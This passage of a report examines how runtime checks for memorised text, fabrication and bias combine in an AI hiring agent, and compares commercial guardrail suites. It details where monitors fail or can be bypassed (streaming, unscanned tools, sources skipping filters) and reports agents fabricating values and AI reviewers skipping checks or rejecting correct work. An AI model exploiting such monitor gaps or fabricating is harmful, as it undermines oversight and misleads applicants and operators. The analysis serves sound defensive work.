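Detecting this requires knowing what the complete data should contain, such as the number of rows in the table or a marker at the end of a file. In the recruitment example, the software can count 60 CVs in the folder before the run starts. If a tool then returns only 30, the software can stop the agent before it scores anyone. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this kind of check, and it would not catch a file with the right number of rows but wrong values in them.

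## What happens when the checks run together in one agent?

An operator can check the number of CVs in the folder before the model generates anything. Other checks run while the model generates, on the finished text, just before an irreversible action, or over the logs of many runs. Covering all three failures takes several checks, and their delays and false alarms add up.

### Where to place each check

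Microsoft estimates that its controls add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they scan an agent. If they scan the input, every tool call, every tool response and the final output, a run with 20 tool calls has 42 such points and a total delay of about 2 to 4 seconds. Sampling is much slower, because the methods that *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reviews need 5 to 20 answers to each question.

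| Failure | Check and place | Access needed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Probe on the prompt, before generation | Activations | 0.06–0.14 seconds |
| Memorised text | Filter on runs of tokens, during generation | Control over token choice, and an index | One lookup per token |
| Memorised text | Index search, on finished text or a tool call | The text and an index | 10–20 milliseconds in GitHub Copilot |
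| Fabrication | Probe on each token, during generation | Activations | Almost none |
| Fabrication | Comparison with documents and tool results, on finished text | The text and the run's records | 76–162 milliseconds in HaluGate, more for long files |
| Fabrication | Repeated sampling, before an irreversible action | Extra calls to the model | 5–20 answers per question |
| Bias | Classifier for offensive statements, on finished text | The text | 50–100 milliseconds |
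| Bias | Counterfactual test, before an irreversible action | Saved inputs and tool results | Several extra runs per applicant |
| Bias | Selection rates, over logs | Decisions and group labels | Weeks or months, until there are enough applicants |

In the recruitment example, the company can correct a database entry the next morning, but it can't take back a rejection email, so the slow checks belong just before the email. A check on finished text helps only if the software holds the text until the check is complete. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, part of the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, warns that if an application streams an answer, the filter may mark it as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

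*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that searching the conversation for each value an agent is about to send in a tool call is a poor way to detect fabrication. The search would miss the 51% to 57% of fabricated values that appeared somewhere in the conversation, as when an agent enters one applicant's phone number in another's record. It would also flag the 19% to 27% of sound values that the agent had derived instead of copying. Its AUROC was 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.73 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used the model's activations scored 0.97 and 0.93, but customers of closed models can't use it.

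### Rare failures and repeated steps

Suppose that 2% of an agent's outputs are bad, and that a check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 outputs, the check catches 180 of the 200 bad ones and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 27% of its alarms are correct. Adding a second check with the same error rates changes the result in a way that depends on how the operator combines them:

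| Rule for raising an alarm | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Either of two checks | 198 | 2 | 956 | 17% |
| Both of two checks | 162 | 38 | 25 | 87% |

Requiring both checks to agree suits an action such as blocking a report, where false alarms do serious harm. The figures are based on the assumption that the two checks make independent errors. If both use the same language model to compare a claim with the same CV, they may make the same mistakes, and the second check would add little.

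False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a check has a 5% false-positive rate at each of 20 independent steps, 64% of faultless runs would raise at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Running three independent checks at every step, each with that rate, would increase the share to 95%. To keep it at 5% with a single check, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.26% per step.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent, since the agent often reuses the same text. Suppose one run in ten involves a job description that sets off the copying filter at half of that run's steps, and other runs never set it off. The false-positive rate still averages 5% per step, but only about 10% of faultless runs raise an alarm. The average is one false alarm per run, the same as with independent steps, but in this example the alarms are concentrated in fewer runs.

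Dependence also makes repeated checks less useful for catching real failures. If Zielinski's invented certificate appears in the agent's notes, the database and the report, three independent checks with 90% recall would miss all three copies one time in 1,000. If the check's errors are identical each time, so that it catches either all three copies or none, it would miss them all one time in ten. Real hiring decisions also show this kind of dependence. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that people who applied for several jobs screened by the same vendor were more likely to be rejected for all of them than if the decisions had been independent.

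### Block, mask, revise or flag?

Blocking stops the failure, but a false alarm can stop the whole task. In Microsoft's Foundry, a blocked tool call halts the agent until the user sends another message. A recruitment agent that stopped in the evening would leave the remaining applicants unscored until someone noticed. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes gentler options in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library that can replace an answer with a statement that the agent doesn't know, or deliver the answer with a warning. NeMo's fact check also blocks an answer if the judge model runs out of tokens before giving a verdict, so a sudden rise in blocked answers may come from the judge's settings rather than the agent.

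Masking removes one item and keeps the rest. Bedrock can mask personal data instead of blocking the text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. Masking works well for a stray phone number, but numbers that came from the CVs should stay, and masking can't correct an unfair score.

A check can also flag output without blocking it, which lets the reader decide whether to use it. For example, Microsoft's code scanner can let matching code through with the address and licence of the original attached. Microsoft says that Foundry's controls on models can either label or block what they detect, but its controls on agents can only block. An operator therefore can't run a Foundry agent with a label-only setting to count false alarms before turning on blocking.

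Asking the agent to revise keeps the task moving, but there is little evidence of how often it works. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an automatic correction feature with examples but no success rates. In one example, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the feature corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The new answer matches the source's figure but omits the date, so the customer can't tell that the rate may be outdated.

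The best evidence on revision comes from Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, which reduced fabrication, but part of that effect may come from the advice the monitor gave during the run. Revising copied text may only produce a near-verbatim version, as happened when MemFree blocked exact copies.

Asking a model to ignore the faulty text may not be enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research in which earlier scores still influenced language models acting as judges after the models were warned to disregard them. It also cites a study of code review in which removing misleading information restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning them about it did not. If Zielinski's certificate turns out to be invented, the software should therefore delete it from the agent's notes before asking for a new score.

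### How well do people review an agent's output?

A person who spent three minutes on each of the 670 alarms in the example would need about 34 hours to review them all. Reviewers may also follow the agent's recommendation instead of correcting it.

In a 2025 University of Washington study, 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated language models. People with no AI help or a neutral AI chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates, according to HR Dive. With a moderately biased AI, their choices shifted to match its preference. With a severely biased one, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that reviewers followed the AI's racial preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted by nearly 50 percentage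 points in some conditions.

The people in the study saw recommendations without any warning, so the study does not show how they would respond to a warning about bias. It is still strong evidence against relying only on a final human decision to remove bias, because the head of operations would see Okafor's 5.8 before forming an opinion.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation, which finds that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, and that people miss problems the aid did not flag. In the example, the 20 missed failures are among the 9,330 outputs that raised no alarm, so a reviewer who sees only the alarms will never find them. A random sample of 500 of those 9,330 outputs would contain about one of the failures.

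People are less likely to over-rely on an AI if they decide before seeing its recommendation. The head of operations could score a few CVs first and then compare those scores with the agent's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which people rated such designs less favourably than ones that take less effort, so operators may have to require this step. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. An alarm about a certificate should therefore come with the relevant page of the CV, which is much easier to check than a paragraph justifying a score of 5.8.

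Some companies use a second language model as the reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* tested how such reviewers respond to a false error rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up every time and no wrong figure reached the client. Skipping the lookups saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes later, because the experiment assumed that each error would waste 600 minutes. Skipping them would have saved time overall only if each error had wasted less than about 95 minutes.

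AI reviewers can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements and found that long descriptions of how the work was done led some AI reviewers to confidently reject correct work, though the descriptions did not make AI reviewers miss errors. An operator who measures only how many errors the reviewer catches would not notice these wrong rejections.

### Where checks work against each other

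The best-measured conflict is between preventing fabrication and getting work done. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers as well as its fabrications, and Obeso and colleagues' probe stopped many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Staying close to a source helps an answer pass a grounding check but makes it more likely to trigger a copying filter, which searches for text that matches a source. Gemini users' reports of blocked summaries suggest how the two can conflict, but nobody has measured how often they do. Checking each match against the run's records would reduce the conflict.

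Suppressing memorised text might also prevent a model from quoting a law or a poem exactly. This has not yet been measured, because the knowledge test that El Zein and colleagues used for their bottleneck layer did not require exact quotations. An agent that needs the wording of a law can retrieve it, although the copying filter may then flag the quotation.

Removing names before the agent reads a CV could reduce bias, but it makes bias harder to monitor if the names also disappear from the logs. The operator could then no longer use names to estimate applicants' groups or swap them in a counterfactual test. This conflict follows from how the checks work, though no experiment has measured its size in a running agent. Operators can avoid much of it by storing voluntary group labels where the agent can't read them. They would still need to monitor the results, because Karvonen and Marks found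 that models responded to candidates' colleges after names were removed.

An agent may also abstain more often for some groups than for others. Suppose, using invented rates, that a grounding check wrongly flags 5% of sound steps for applicants with English documents and 10% for those with Polish ones. Over 20 independent steps, it would interrupt 64% of error-free runs for the first group and 88% for the second. If the agent responds by leaving the applicant unscored, a check meant to prevent fabrication introduces bias. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Kim and colleagues measured large gaps in how filters for image requests handle different English dialects, and some grounding checks officially support only a few languages.

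Amazon's documentation describes two further conflicts but gives no measurements. First, text that an operator marks as a source for Bedrock's grounding check skips the other filters by default, including the one for personal data. The operator has to add a second label for both checks to read it. Second, if the operator has enabled logs of model calls, they contain blocked content in plain text. A memorised phone number could therefore be kept out of the report but remain readable in the log.

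### What the main suites offer

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry | NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | No index of protected works; operators can list exact phrases to block | Checks for text and code | No category of its own |
| Personal data | Detects, then blocks or masks | Control in preview | Detects and masks |
| Unsupported claims | Compares the answer with sources, and with rules the operator writes | Compares the answer with sources, in preview | Compares the answer with sources or with two extra samples |
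| Hateful text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal decisions | No | No | No |

Bedrock's grounding check accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text and 5,000 characters of answer. At 3,000 characters each, the 60 CVs in the recruitment example would total 180,000 characters, so the operator would have to split the work. According to AWS, the filter also combines all the sources in a request, so a certificate in Whitmore's CV could appear to support a claim about Zielinski. Checking each applicant's entry against only that applicant's CV would avoid both problems.

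Bedrock's default version, Classic, supports English, French and Spanish. It lowers the score for anything the source does not state, even a reasonable inference. This suits summaries better than assessments, because an assessment adds a judgement that is not in the CV, such as a rating of 7.1 out of ten. The Standard version allows for reasoning and covers more languages. If an operator later updates the settings without naming the version, Bedrock returns to Classic.

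Bedrock also has automated reasoning checks, which test whether an answer is consistent with logical rules set by the operator. AWS promotes them as a way to deliver "provably truthful responses", but they prove only that consistency. For example, they could confirm that the agent rejected everyone below the pass mark of 6, but not that Okafor's score of 5.8 was fair.

Of the three, only Microsoft has a built-in check for copied text. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, this check and groundedness detection work only in English, and the copying check needs at least 110 characters. Groundedness detection does not yet work on Foundry agents, and Microsoft says that adding it to an agent's settings has no effect. Developers who build their own agents can call both checks through an experimental extension for LangChain, a software framework for agents. Foundry's scans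 of tool calls and responses cover only certain tools, including Bing search and browser automation, so an operator should check whether the agent's tools are on Microsoft's list.

NeMo is easier to adapt because operators can combine its checks with other models and outside services. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* includes categories for personal data, fact-checking and agent security. NVIDIA says the personal-data check can scan retrieved text as well as inputs and outputs. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how to enforce the same rules on tool calls by routing the calls through a gateway.

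When there are no documents to check an answer against, NeMo generates two extra answers and uses a model to check whether they agree with the original. This is a variation on SelfCheckGPT, which was only moderately accurate in tests by Li and colleagues, even with five samples. NeMo can also use AlignScore, a model that compares an answer with its source and for which *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* cites an AUROC of 0.87. Neither result is for NeMo as a whole.

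Independent tests of the complete commercial suites are scarce. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure filters on safety rules from several fields, including the professional rules for lawyers in Washington, DC, and Texas. On the legal examples, Bedrock wrongly flagged an average of 6.7% of harmless items for Washington and 3.6% for Texas, and Azure flagged none. Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta, wrongly flagged 87.5% of the Washington items. A filter that never flags anything would also have no false alarms, so Azure's zero doesn't show that it works well. The test covered harmful content, so it gives no error rates for copied passages or false claims.

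None of the three suites lists a check for unequal decisions, and their hate filters would pass Okafor's polite rejection letter. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane can evaluate an agent's live traffic continuously and send an alert when a measure crosses a threshold. Its listed measures are task adherence, tool-call accuracy, safety and quality, so an operator would have to add a comparison of selection rates across groups. Records of real decisions can reveal such differences. Stanford HAI found significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants in a large set of AI hiring recommendations.
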